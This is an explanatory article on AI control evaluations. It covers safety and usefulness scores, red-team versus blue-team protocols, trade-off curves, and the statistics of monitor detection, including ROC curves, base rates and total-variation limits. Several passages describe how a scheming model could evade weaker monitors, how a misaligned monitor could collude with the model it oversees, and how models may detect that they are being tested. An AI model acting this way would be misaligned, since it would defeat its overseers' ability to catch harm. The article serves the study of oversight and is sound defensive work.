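# Control evaluations: measuring how controllable an AI system is by the trade-off between safety and usefulness

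## What a control evaluation is and what it measures

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would still work if the model were deliberately trying to defeat them. It produces two scores. The safety score measures how often the safeguards prevent a harm that the testers defined beforehand, and the usefulness score measures how much legitimate work still gets done while the safeguards are running. Most control evaluations involve large language models, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. Control evaluations are part of AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of a model that might be hostile.

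In engineering, "control" usually means managing a system so that it reaches a desired outcome despite disturbances, often with a feedback loop. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 researchers, developers and officials, starts from that meaning and then defines AI control more narrowly, as set-ups that can monitor and intervene effectively even while the AI system is trying to subvert them. Ordinary disturbances, such as the changes in weather that a thermostat has to handle, are not deliberate attempts to defeat the controls.

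In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) trace concern about controlling AI systems back to at least 2010, and to proposals from 2012 for confining an AI system in a "box" and watching its output. They add that careful analysis and experiments came only recently. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the control evaluation in 2023.

### A model whose intentions nobody can verify

A hypothetical software company has a capable model write 1,000 changes to its code each week, and most of them are good. The company cannot establish whether the model has some aim of its own and would plant a hidden flaw in the code if it was unlikely to be caught. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to this problem in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They use "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's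 intent, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable method for assessing how misaligned a given model is.

The company could avoid all risk from the model by not using it, but it would then get no work from it. At the other extreme, it could accept every change the model makes without reading it. Shah and colleagues look for an option in between. They borrow an idea from computer security and treat the model like an untrusted insider, a person with a real job and access who may abuse both.

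An *untrusted model* is a capable model that its developer cannot rule out as a deliberate adversary. It may well be harmless, but the developer lacks the evidence to be confident of that. A *trusted model* is one, usually weaker, that the developer is confident will not deliberately cause harm. The company might have a trusted model read each change and estimate how likely it is to be harmful. Whatever does this job is the *monitor*, whether it is a model, a fixed rule or a person. The company's engineers can read code too, but slowly. The *audit budget* is the amount of work that trusted people can properly review, for example 20 changes a week. The *protocol* specifies which model writes the code, what checks it, which changes go to the engineers, and what happens to the changes that look bad.

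A second copy of the strong model would probably read code better than any trusted model, but it might collude with the model it monitors. Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned monitor could choose not to report what the other model does. One remedy they discuss is to let only weaker, trusted models supervise.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that works on control, proposes calling a model "trusted" if its behaviour in a control evaluation is representative of its behaviour in deployment, in every respect critical to safety. A trusted monitor can therefore perform poorly. It may miss half the flaws in the code, provided it also misses them in the test, because the safety score then already reflects the misses. The dangerous monitor is one that reports flaws in the test but does not report them in deployment. Clymer and colleagues therefore require a separate argument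 that the monitor, which they call a "watchdog", is reliable, based on evidence about how it behaves rather than on what the safeguards permit. If that argument is wrong, the safety score may be too high, and the test will not reveal the error.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Shah and colleagues define a control evaluation as using red teaming, a simulated attack by people on one's own side, to assess how well a protocol prevents unsafe outputs from an AI system. They intend the result to be evidence for a control safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were misaligned.

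The testers begin by defining the harm. For the imaginary company, it might be a working security flaw of a specified kind in code that reaches customers. To avoid causing real damage, the testers use a proxy for the harm, which must be concrete enough for everyone to agree on whether it occurred. Shah and colleagues simplify the task by considering only catastrophic outcomes, and they still call it challenging. The choice of harm limits what the rest of the evaluation can show. A protocol that stops planted security flaws may not stop a model from leaking customers' data, so a safety score for the first harm doesn't measure safety against the second.

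Evaluators next specify the tasks and the resources: which work the model will do, how many trials there will be, which models count as trusted, how large the audit budget is, and what each side may know and do. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research to American defence and intelligence agencies, recommend writing such things down before testing starts, together with the failure rate that the agency will accept. For example, an entry might say that testers with stated experience, resources and access to the model should find no more than X failures over Y trials in Z thousand hours of work. Without such a commitment, a developer can adjust the budget or the acceptable failure rate after an unwelcome result until the result looks fine. Pistillo and Stix write that the science is not close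 to supplying an exact threshold for deceptive behaviour, so for now an acceptable failure rate mainly serves to identify what is clearly intolerable.

Once the terms are fixed, the *blue team* designs and chooses a protocol. At the software company, they might have the trusted model rate how suspicious each change is, then send the 20 highest-rated changes to the engineers and let the rest through.

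The *red team* then plays the untrusted model's part against that protocol. In Shah and colleagues' description, human red-teamers control all the untrusted models in the scenario and try to cause the defined harm despite the safeguards. They leave the trusted models alone because the test treats those as reliable tools. Testers assume such determined opposition because, as Clymer and colleagues explain, a control argument is deliberately conservative and supposes that the untrusted party pursues its best available strategy for causing harm. A high safety score can result from a weak red team as well as from a strong protocol, so Pistillo and Stix want evidence that the red team was at least as good at subverting the safeguards as a misaligned model could be.

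Some versions add a judge as a third party. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes a "builder-breaker" process in which the blue team argues that its measures would prevent an unacceptable outcome. The red team argues that they would not, and has to propose at least one way the outcome could happen. The process is meant to produce an evaluation that both teams agree on, which guards against the blue team testing only the dangers it has already dealt with.

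Last, the testers record two scores. The safety score is the share of trials in which the red team fails to cause the defined harm. The usefulness score is the share of legitimate work completed when the model works normally under the same protocol, without the red team. Testers can also report other measures, and *Simulated Control Evals* (2026) lists how often attacks succeed, how often a monitor catches them, and how much safety a given audit budget provides. Each setting of the protocol has its own pair of scores, and a blue team that sends more changes to review, or rejects them more readily, will usually raise the safety score and lower the usefulness score.

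### Why the two scores need two different models

The safety score assumes that the model is trying to sabotage its work, and the usefulness score assumes that it is working honestly. The company has only one model, so both assumptions can't be true, but using the same behaviour for both scores would be worse.

If the model behaved normally throughout the evaluation, it would attempt no deliberate harm, so a protocol with no safeguards would score as well on safety as the most careful one. If the red team ran the model throughout, the usefulness score would measure how much honest work a saboteur gets done, which is of little interest to a company deciding whether the model is worth having. The company hopes the model is honest, and it needs to know how much useful work would be lost to the safeguards if they turned out to be unnecessary. The monitor might wrongly reject good changes, for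 example, or a weaker model might do badly on tasks that the stronger one wasn't trusted with.

Without a usefulness score, a blue team could win the contest every time by refusing to use the untrusted model.

The protocol has to be the same in both runs, because in real use nobody knows which kind of model they have. If the blue team set the monitor strictly for the sabotaging model and leniently for the honest one, it would report a pair of safety and usefulness scores that no real deployment could achieve.

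The safety score is therefore conditional on the AI system scheming, which means pursuing aims of its own while hiding them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* expresses this as the probability of an unacceptable outcome given that the system will scheme. A safety score of 95% means that a schemer would succeed in 5% of attempts. If the company puts the chance that its model is a schemer at 10%, the chance of harm on any one occasion when a schemer would make an attempt is 0.5%. The control evaluation provides the 5% but not the 10%, which at present is mostly a matter of judgement.

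This calculation excludes ordinary mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without realising it. Shah and colleagues put these in a separate category and look to standard engineering practice, such as testing, to reduce them.

### How it differs from testing capability or alignment

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to. Unlike either, a control evaluation tests the model together with its safeguards, and the testers assume the model is inclined to cause harm instead of trying to detect whether it is.

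Control evaluations are closely related to capability tests. Shah and colleagues observe, in discussing human misuse, that attacking a system with no safeguards amounts to checking whether the model has the dangerous capability. In that sense, a capability test is a control evaluation with an empty protocol. But the two can give different results. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a model might be able to develop a weapon of mass destruction with unrestricted internet access but not under monitoring. The capability test would show that the model is dangerous, while the control evaluation might not.

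While models are weak, the capability test is preferable because it requires no assumptions about monitors or engineers. It stops being reassuring once a model has the capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on "inability" arguments at first and lose them as their systems cross dangerous thresholds. It also notes that control arguments still lack well-established methods and have not been stress-tested in the real world. For some harms, the change may already be under way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI capabilities for biochemical misuse have surpassed those of PhD-level experts on some benchmarks. Doing well on a benchmark is far from producing a weapon, but it is now harder to argue that a model could not help to produce one.

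Alignment tests have a different weakness: a model that behaves well may be well-intentioned, or it may have recognised the test. According to the 2026 document, models can now often detect when someone is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy. Pistillo and Stix conclude that finding no evidence of scheming does not establish its absence, and they describe safeguards as a secondary parachute in case the tests for scheming fail. Control evaluations test those safeguards. They do not rely on catching a model misbehaving of its own accord, because the red team supplies the misbehaviour.

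A drawback of control evaluations is that they don't reveal the model's real intentions. The safety score depends on the safeguards, so a benign model with poor safeguards can score lower than a hostile model with good ones.

### When the model outgrows its monitor

One reason to trust a model is that it is too weak to scheme. According to Shah and colleagues, a model pursuing a hidden aim would need to understand the situation it is deployed in, see why concealment would help it, and be subtle enough to succeed. A developer who can show that a model lacks these abilities has a good reason to use it as a monitor. But this also limits how capable the monitor can be, because the developer can only move to a stronger one when there is evidence for trusting it. The untrusted models have no such limit, and the developer can make each new one as capable as money and technique allow.

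The *capability gap* is the difference in general ability between the overseen model and its monitor. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as this gap widens, especially at machine speed and scale. Clymer and colleagues see two ways control could fail with very capable systems. First, the system might evade even the best practical safeguards, partly because it does work that people cannot easily evaluate. The engineers at the imaginary company would still read their 20 changes a week, but they might no longer understand them. Second, the system might devise plans that no red team had thought of, in which case the safety score would mostly reflect the red team's limits.

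But Shah and colleagues also expect monitoring to benefit from progress in AI, since better models can make better monitors. A more capable untrusted model should also complete more of the legitimate work. I don't expect argument alone to settle which effect is larger.

To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to measure how the safety and usefulness scores change when the untrusted model improves faster than the trusted one. The 2026 Singapore document still lists the monitoring of smarter untrusted systems by people and weaker, relatively trusted models as an open research problem. It adds that the alignment of AI overseers is itself unverified, while developers are rapidly handing more of their internal safety oversight to AI.

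## How the two scores and the trade-off curve are computed

Both scores are proportions, and the main difficulty in computing them is deciding what to count. For safety, the testers count the red team's attempts:

safety = 1 − (attempts that cause the defined harm ÷ all attempts)

Suppose the red team at the imaginary software company makes 100 attempts to get a security flaw to customers, and 30 succeed. The safety score is 70%. Suppose also that the monitor caught only 50 of the attempts, and the other 20 failures got past it but didn't work because the red team had built the flaw badly. Because the protocol didn't stop those 20, testers can leave them out and divide the 50 catches by the remaining 80 attempts, which gives 62.5%. If a more skilled attacker had made all 20 work, the score would have been 50%. The safeguards are the same in every case, so two protocols are comparable only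 if the testers treated botched attempts the same way for both.

For usefulness, the testers count honest work:

usefulness = legitimate tasks completed under the protocol ÷ legitimate tasks set

The task set has to include tasks that the protocol keeps away from the strong model. Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, simulated 1.35 million cases in a made-up process for handling payment disputes and found that narrowing what an AI agent may do can make it safer but less useful. If the software company barred its model from some of the code and then left out the tasks that involve that code, the usefulness score would not include the loss.

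### Scaling usefulness against a baseline

A usefulness score of 76% could be good or bad. If the company's trusted model can complete 75% of the tasks by itself, the strong model and all its safeguards add one percentage point. Testers can show this by rescaling the score:

normalised usefulness = (protocol − trusted model alone) ÷ (strong model unguarded − trusted model alone)

A result of 100% means that the safeguards prevent no useful work, and 0% means that the company would complete as many tasks without the strong model. The result is negative if the safeguards block so much work that the trusted model alone would do better. *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (2026) uses this scale for usefulness, and for safety it uses the narrower count that leaves out botched attempts. The formula has the same form as "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2023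 and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes. That measure shows how much of a strong model's potential remains when it is trained on a weak model's answers.

The choice of baseline can change how much usefulness a safeguard appears to lose. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that safety and usefulness conflict less than people assume, and cites a defence against data theft under which an AI agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% undefended. Measured from a baseline of zero, the defended agent kept 92% of its usefulness. But if a trusted model could have completed 70% of the tasks alone, the undefended agent would add only 14 percentage points, and the defence would remove half of that gain.

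The paper also objects to using an unguarded agent as the standard, because no regulated business would deploy one. This is a fair criticism of how people describe the usefulness lost to safeguards, but it doesn't affect comparisons between protocols on the same tasks. Changing the top of the scale multiplies all their normalised scores by the same factor.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The company's strong model completes 80% of its tasks, and its trusted model completes 60%. The monitor gives each piece of work a suspicion rating, and the company withholds anything rated above a threshold. The blue team tries three thresholds:

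| Setting | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Usefulness | Normalised usefulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 50% | 79.2% | 96% | 50% |
| Moderate | 5% | 75% | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Strict | 20% | 92% | 64% | 20% | 92% |

Usefulness is 80% × (1 − false-alarm rate), so the moderate setting, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, scores 80% × 95% = 76%. Its normalised usefulness is (76 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 80%.

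This calculation assumes that false alarms are equally likely on successful and failed work. They may be more likely on failed work, because faulty code can look suspicious. In the extreme case, all of the strict setting's false alarms would fall on the 20% of tasks that the model had failed anyway, and usefulness would stay at 80%. Testers should therefore use the formula only for a first estimate, and measure usefulness by running the honest tasks through the whole protocol and counting the successes.

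The safety column repeats the detection rate. This is correct if the red team makes only one harmful attempt, withholding the work prevents the harm, and every attempt the monitor misses succeeds.

### Dominance and the curve

One operating point *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat-based tool for choosing between competing aims, gives an example with delivery plans. Two of the plans take 35 minutes per order, but one costs €15,000 and the other €14,000, so the cheaper one dominates. A third plan takes 36 minutes and costs €9,000. Whether it is better than the €14,000 plan depends on how much a minute per order is worth.

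None of the company's three settings dominates another, because each stricter setting is safer but less useful. The company could also use the strong model with no safeguards, which gives 80% usefulness and, if every unopposed attempt at harm succeeds, 0% safety. Or it could use the trusted model alone, which gives 60% usefulness and 100% safety, since a trusted model makes no deliberate attempts at harm. Using the trusted model alone dominates withholding everything, which is just as safe but completes no work.

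The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, consists of the points that no other available point dominates. On a graph with usefulness along the bottom and safety up the side, the company's curve starts at the bottom right with the unguarded model. It climbs steeply at first, because the lenient setting gains 50 points of safety and loses 0.8 points of usefulness. Moving from lenient to moderate gains 25 points of safety and loses 3.2 of usefulness, a ratio of about 8 to 1. Moving from moderate to strict gains only 17 points of safety and loses 12 of usefulness. The last step, to the trusted model alone, gains 8 points of safety and loses 4 of usefulness.

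A company has to give up usefulness for more safety only when its protocol is on this curve. If the protocol lies below the curve, switching to a better one can improve both scores. Shah and colleagues recommend researching designs that move the curve outward, as well as choosing a point on it carefully. For example, a better monitor might raise the moderate setting's detection rate to 85% with no extra false alarms.

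### Tossing a coin between two settings

The company could also vary its threshold at random. If it tosses a fair coin for each piece of work, and uses the lenient setting for heads and the strict one for tails, its scores are the averages:

usefulness = (79.2% + 64%) ÷ 2 = 71.6%

safety = (50% + 92%) ÷ 2 = 71%

The moderate setting, with 76% usefulness and 75% safety, beats this mixture on both scores. The company could match that usefulness by weighting the coin to choose the lenient setting about 79% of the time, but safety would then be about 59%.

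If a different monitor's moderate setting detected only 55% of attempts, the weighted coin would give the same usefulness as that setting and more safety. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett prove that choosing between any two classifiers with a suitably weighted coin can give any pair of detection and false-alarm rates on the straight line between the two classifiers' own rates. Their proof covers any system that sorts cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and honest accounts. The result applies to this example because safety equals the detection rate and usefulness falls in a straight line as false alarms rise.

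The averages are valid only if the untrusted model can't see how the coin landed, which is plausible when the coin sets a hidden threshold. They aren't valid when the coin decides which model gets each task, because a hostile strong model knows which tasks it has received and can make its one attempt on any of them. Suppose the company randomly sends 68% of tasks to the trusted model and the rest to the strong model under the moderate setting. Averaging gives 65% usefulness and 92% safety, which would dominate the strict setting. But the correct safety figure is 75%, because the monitor catches the strong model's attempt 75% of the time, however few tasks that model gets.

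### Weighted sums

To choose a single point, the company could give each score a weight and add the results:

weighted sum = *w* × safety + (1 − *w*) × usefulness

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much a point of safety is worth relative to a point of usefulness. At 0.5, they are worth the same. In practice, the weight reflects how the company compares expected losses. Provost and Fawcett write the expected cost of a classifier as the chance of each kind of case, times the error rate on it, times the cost of the error. For the company, the value of safety depends on how likely the model is to be a schemer and how much damage a successful attempt would do. The value of usefulness depends on how much work there is and what it is worth.

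Suppose each of 1,000 weekly tasks is worth $100, and a successful attempt would cost $10 million. If the chance that the model is a schemer that will make an attempt that week is 0.1%, *w* is about 0.09, and the lenient setting is best. At 0.5%, *w* is about 0.33, and the moderate setting is best. At 1%, *w* is about 0.50, and using the trusted model alone is best. The weighted sum therefore depends on the chance of scheming, which the safety score leaves out and the company can only guess.

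An equally weighted sum of safety and usefulness can also favour different settings depending on how usefulness is scaled. With the original usefulness scores, the trusted model alone has the highest sum, at 80, and the moderate setting has 75.5. With normalised usefulness, the moderate setting has the highest sum, at 77.5, and the trusted model alone drops to 50. The underlying results and the frontier are the same in both cases.

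Another problem is that no value of *w* gives the strict setting the highest score. It beats the moderate setting only if *w* is above 0.41, and it beats the trusted model alone only if *w* is below 0.33. Yet no other option dominates it. It would be the best choice for a company that required at least 90% safety, because it completes 64% of tasks and the only other option that is safe enough completes 60%.

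The reason is the shape of the curve. A set of points is *convex* if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The strict setting lies below the line from the moderate setting to the trusted model alone, and the company can't reach that line, because the coin toss between models doesn't work. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, states the two theorems that apply here:

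- An option with the best weighted sum is never one that some other option beats on every score.
- If the attainable set, together with every point worse than something in it, is convex, then every point on the frontier has the best weighted sum for some choice of weights.

Without convexity, the second guarantee fails, and weighted sums can miss whole sections of the frontier. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives the worst case, a frontier that curves inward along its whole length, where weighted sums find only the two ends. The first guarantee can also fail if the company sets *w* to 1 and ignores usefulness. Withholding all work then ties with using the trusted model alone, although the trusted model is the better choice because it is more useful.

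### Three ways to get one number

Three common ways to reduce a trade-off curve to a single number are to take a weighted sum of the safety and usefulness scores, to compare protocols' usefulness at a fixed safety score, and to compare their safety at a fixed usefulness score.

Testers can report safety at a fixed level of usefulness. Research on monitors often does something close to this by fixing the false-alarm rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors by how much harmful behaviour they detect when they flag fewer than 10% of harmless cases. The paper does not use the F1 score, a popular single-number measure of accuracy, because it changes with the proportion of harmful cases in the test, and harmful cases are far more common in a benchmark than in real use. Fixing the false-alarm rate also lets the blue team set the threshold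 from honest work alone, before it has seen any attacks. But the rate has to suit the deployment. At the imaginary company, 10% of harmless work would be 100 code changes a week, and its engineers can review only 20.

Alternatively, testers can report usefulness at a required level of safety. This suits an organisation that has committed in advance to an acceptable failure rate, as Pistillo and Stix recommend. The results may show that no setting of a protocol meets the requirement.

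The choice between these methods matters when two curves cross. Suppose the company can buy a second monitor, also invented, that specialises in blatant flaws. At false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, it detects 60%, 70% and 80% of attempts, while the original detects 50%, 75% and 92%. The specialist is better at the lenient setting and worse at the others. If the company considers only these six operating points, the comparison comes out as follows:

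| Measure | Original monitor | Specialist monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety with usefulness of at least 79% | 50% | **60%** |
| Safety with usefulness of at least 64% | **92%** | 80% |
| Usefulness with safety of at least 60% | 76% | **79.2%** |
| Usefulness with safety of at least 75% | **76%** | 64% |
| Best weighted sum, *w* = 0.1 | 76.3 | **77.3** |
| Best weighted sum, *w* = 0.5 | **78** | 73 |

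Each method can favour either monitor, depending on the level or weight chosen, so evaluators should also fix this choice before testing.

Crossing curves are common, at least among older classifiers. Provost and Fawcett describe a study by Andrew Bradley that compared six learning methods on six medical data sets. No single method was best at every threshold on any of the data sets. In their own work with Ron Kohavi, one method was best at every threshold on only one of ten data sets. Provost and Fawcett also criticise the area under the curve, another popular summary, because the classifier with the largest area may not be the best one at the threshold people will use. Monitors built from language models may behave differently, but a claim that one is better than another needs to be based on their whole curves.

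The company may not need to rank the monitors, because it could buy both and use the specialist for the lenient setting and the original for a stricter one. Its frontier would then combine the best points of both curves.

### Costs that the usefulness score leaves out

Suppose the company now sends flagged work to its engineers, who release whatever is harmless, instead of withholding all of it. If they make no mistakes, usefulness is 80% at all three settings, and the strict setting dominates the others. But with 1,000 honest changes a week, the engineers have to read 10 at the lenient setting, 50 at the moderate one and 200 at the strict one. At half an hour each, this takes 5, 25 or 100 hours a week, which neither score includes.

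An audit budget partly accounts for this by ruling out settings that need too much review. If the company can do only 20 reviews a week, it can use only the lenient setting. Provost and Fawcett treat the same problem as choosing the best set of cases for a workforce of fixed size. They note that the best classifier can change just because the total number of cases grows, even if the workforce stays the same.

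Delay is harder to include in the usefulness score, which counts a code change that waited three days for review the same as one that went out at once, although the first may have held up other people's work. The amount of computing needed also depends on the monitor's design. Some of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues test run once for each message from the AI agent, and another runs twice, first to extract suspicious passages and then to judge them. The researchers call the cost of monitoring an important separate axis, but their main results concern detection.

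Lim calls the operational and financial cost of adding safeguards the "control tax", and reports the auditing burden and the cost separately from usefulness. Lim's figures come from a simulation and are not evidence about real payment systems, but the separation is sensible. Converting hours and computing bills into lost tasks and subtracting them from usefulness would require choosing another exchange rate. Keeping cost as a third score avoids that choice, but fewer protocols will then dominate one another, because a protocol that is worse on both safety and usefulness can stay on the frontier if it costs less.

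## How well a weaker monitor can tell harmful work from harmless work

The imaginary company's safety score depends on how well its weaker, trusted model can tell harmful code changes from harmless ones. Statisticians have standard measures of a monitor's mistakes, and a short proof shows how many mistakes are unavoidable, however capable the monitor is.

### Suspicion scores and the ROC curve

A monitor rates each piece of work, and researchers call this rating a *suspicion score*. Pramod and colleagues use a scale of 1 to 10, average several ratings of the same work, and flag the work if the average reaches a threshold.

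Averaging helps because a coarse scale leaves few thresholds to choose from. Suppose the company's monitor gives only whole numbers, and in a typical week it rates 5 of the 1,000 changes at 10 and another 25 at 9. The engineers have time to read 20 changes, but a threshold of 10 gives them 5 and a threshold of 9 gives them 30. They could read all the 10s and a random 15 of the 9s. With averaged ratings, such as 9.3 and 8.7, they could instead read the 20 changes rated most suspicious.

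Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. An *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots both rates at every threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. A monitor that guesses at random produces a straight diagonal line, because it flags the same share of harmful and harmless work. A perfect monitor reaches the top left corner, where it catches all harmful work and raises no false alarms. Unlike the trade-off curve, the ROC curve describes only the monitor, not the whole protocol.

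Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful record scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If three harmful records score 9, 6 and 4, and four harmless ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1, there are 12 pairs. The harmful record scores higher in nine of them and ties in one, so the area is 9.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.79.

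The area can depend heavily on what the monitor judges. In one of Pramod and colleagues' tests, outsiders planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an area of 0.99, while monitors that judged the content of the messages reached only 0.52, barely better than guessing.

### Why the area can mislead

The area covers every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and the company can't afford most of them. Its engineers can review 20 of 1,000 changes a week, so only the first 2% of the graph's width matters to them. Two invented monitors show how little the area may reveal about that part:

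| | Area | Detection at 2% false alarms | Detection at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.92 | 0% | 100% |
| Monitor B | 0.92 | 84% | 86% |

Monitor A rates 8% of harmless changes as more suspicious than any harmful one and ranks everything else correctly, so the engineers would spend all their time on harmless changes. Monitor B identifies 84% of harmful changes with no false alarms but can't distinguish the rest from harmless changes. Monitor B is much better for this company, although a company that could review 10% of its changes would prefer A.

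Real monitors can also have a large area and still miss many of the cases they are meant to catch. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. On one data set, a monitor that combined activations with the text had an area of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the target cases when Gao set its threshold to allow at most 5% false alarms. On another, the area was 0.935 and the detection rate was 72%.

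When Gao tested whether an AI agent would carry out a planted instruction, one monitor had an area of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases with a 5% false-alarm budget. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test had fewer harmful cases than the 40 Gao had planned for, and because the area refers to single runs, while each case groups up to ten runs of the same task. The monitor also raised no false alarms, so its threshold was stricter than the 5% budget required.

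A monitor can work better in practice even as the area under its curve falls. When Gao retrained a monitor to focus on false-alarm rates below 10%, its area fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of harmful cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao calls this finding exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse.

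Researchers met the same problem earlier when studying privacy attacks that try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends reporting detection at low false-alarm rates instead of average accuracy. *ImpMIA* (2025) gives an example in which two methods both have an area under the ROC curve of about 0.81, but one fails at low false-alarm rates.

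A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. If the monitor checks ten steps of each code change, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm per change is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

if the checks are independent. To keep the rate per change at 2%, the company would need about 0.2% per check. In practice, the checks may go wrong together, which would bring the rate per change closer to the rate per check. Gao therefore recommends measuring false alarms on whole tasks.

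Setting a strict threshold also takes many examples of harmless work. The simplest method is to set it at the highest score among *m* harmless cases. The false-alarm rate then exceeds a chosen level *a* only if none of the *m* cases comes from the most suspicious fraction *a* of harmless work, which has probability (1 − *a*)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the company needs 59 independent cases, and for 2% it needs 149. Those cases must also resemble the work the monitor will see later. In Gao's test with planted instructions, thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% for some monitors.

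### When almost every flag is false

Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor detects 90% of harmful outputs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among a million outputs, the expected numbers are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are real, or about 0.9%. The general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is

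share of flags that are real = *bD* ÷ (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

where *b* is the base rate (the share of outputs that are harmful), *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. Many people expect a much higher answer because they overlook the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

The same monitor would look excellent on a benchmark where half the outputs were harmful, because 98.9% of its flags would be correct. Its F1 score, which combines that percentage with the detection rate, would be 0.94 on the benchmark and 0.02 in the deployment above.

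Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intruders. If the software detects every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 harmless entry in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. If the software still detects every intrusion but wrongly flags 1 harmless entry in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such systems.

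The same holds for the monitor in the table. Even if it caught all 100 harmful outputs, only 1% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, and the company would need more than 33,000 harmless cases to confirm that a threshold achieved that rate.

None of this changes the safety score, which depends on the detection rate, not the number of false flags. A company with few outputs may also be able to tolerate false flags. The imaginary company would get only about 10 a week, which is within its audit budget. Its engineers would find one harmful change for every 112 flags they read, after about 56 hours of work, which could be worthwhile if the harm is serious. With a million outputs a week, reading the flags would take about 5,000 hours a week.

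A greater worry is that the engineers may stop paying attention. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggesting that most people lose faith in an alarm when half of its warnings are false. He knew of no such experiments on computer security, but an engineer who has read 100 harmless changes in a row may well skim the next one. A safety score that assumes careful review would then be too high. The company could check for this by occasionally adding a change with a known flaw to the queue.

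A control evaluation can't supply the base rate, because the red team decides how many harmful attempts to make.

### The most that any monitor can learn from one record

Some harmful work leaves a record that looks just like the record of harmless work. No monitor, however capable, can tell the two apart by reading the record. Statisticians measure this limit by comparing how often each kind of record occurs in harmless and in harmful work.

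Suppose the company's monitor sees only a one-line summary of each code change, and that summaries come in four types. The percentages are invented:

| Summary | Harmless changes | Harmful changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| Edit to login code | 25% | 30% | +5 |
| New network connection | 10% | 25% | +15 |
| Removed check | 5% | 15% | +10 |

The *total-variation distance*, or TV, is the largest difference in probability that any set of records can have between harmful and harmless work. Adding up the positive differences gives 5 + 15 + 10 = 30 percentage points, so TV is 0.30. It is 0 when the two columns are identical and 1 when no type of record appears in both.

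TV limits a monitor's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its detection rate and the share of harmless records that it correctly passes:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (*D* + (1 − *F*)) = ½ + ½ × (*D* − *F*)

Any monitor that sees one record divides the possible records into those it flags and those it passes. *D* is the probability that a harmful record falls in the flagged set, and *F* is the probability that a harmless one does. The difference between them can't be larger than TV, because TV is the largest such difference for any set. Therefore

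balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

A monitor that sometimes tosses a coin gets an average over several such divisions, so it can't beat the limit either.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* present this result as Le Cam's lemma and show that a monitor reaches the limit by flagging every record that is more probable in harmful work than in harmless work. In the table, this means flagging everything except routine edits. The monitor then detects 70% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 40% of harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy is 65%, or ½ + ½ × 0.30.

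The company couldn't use that rule, because it would flag about 400 changes a week. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, its best option is to flag a random 40% of the removed checks, the type of summary in which harmful changes are most over-represented. This would detect only 6% of harmful changes. The inequality would allow up to 32%, since it only requires *D* − *F* to be at most 0.30. So TV can rule out a good monitor, but a fairly large TV doesn't guarantee useful detection on a small audit budget.

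*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a similar limit for the area under the ROC curve, which *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) states as

area ≤ ½ + TV − ½ × TV²

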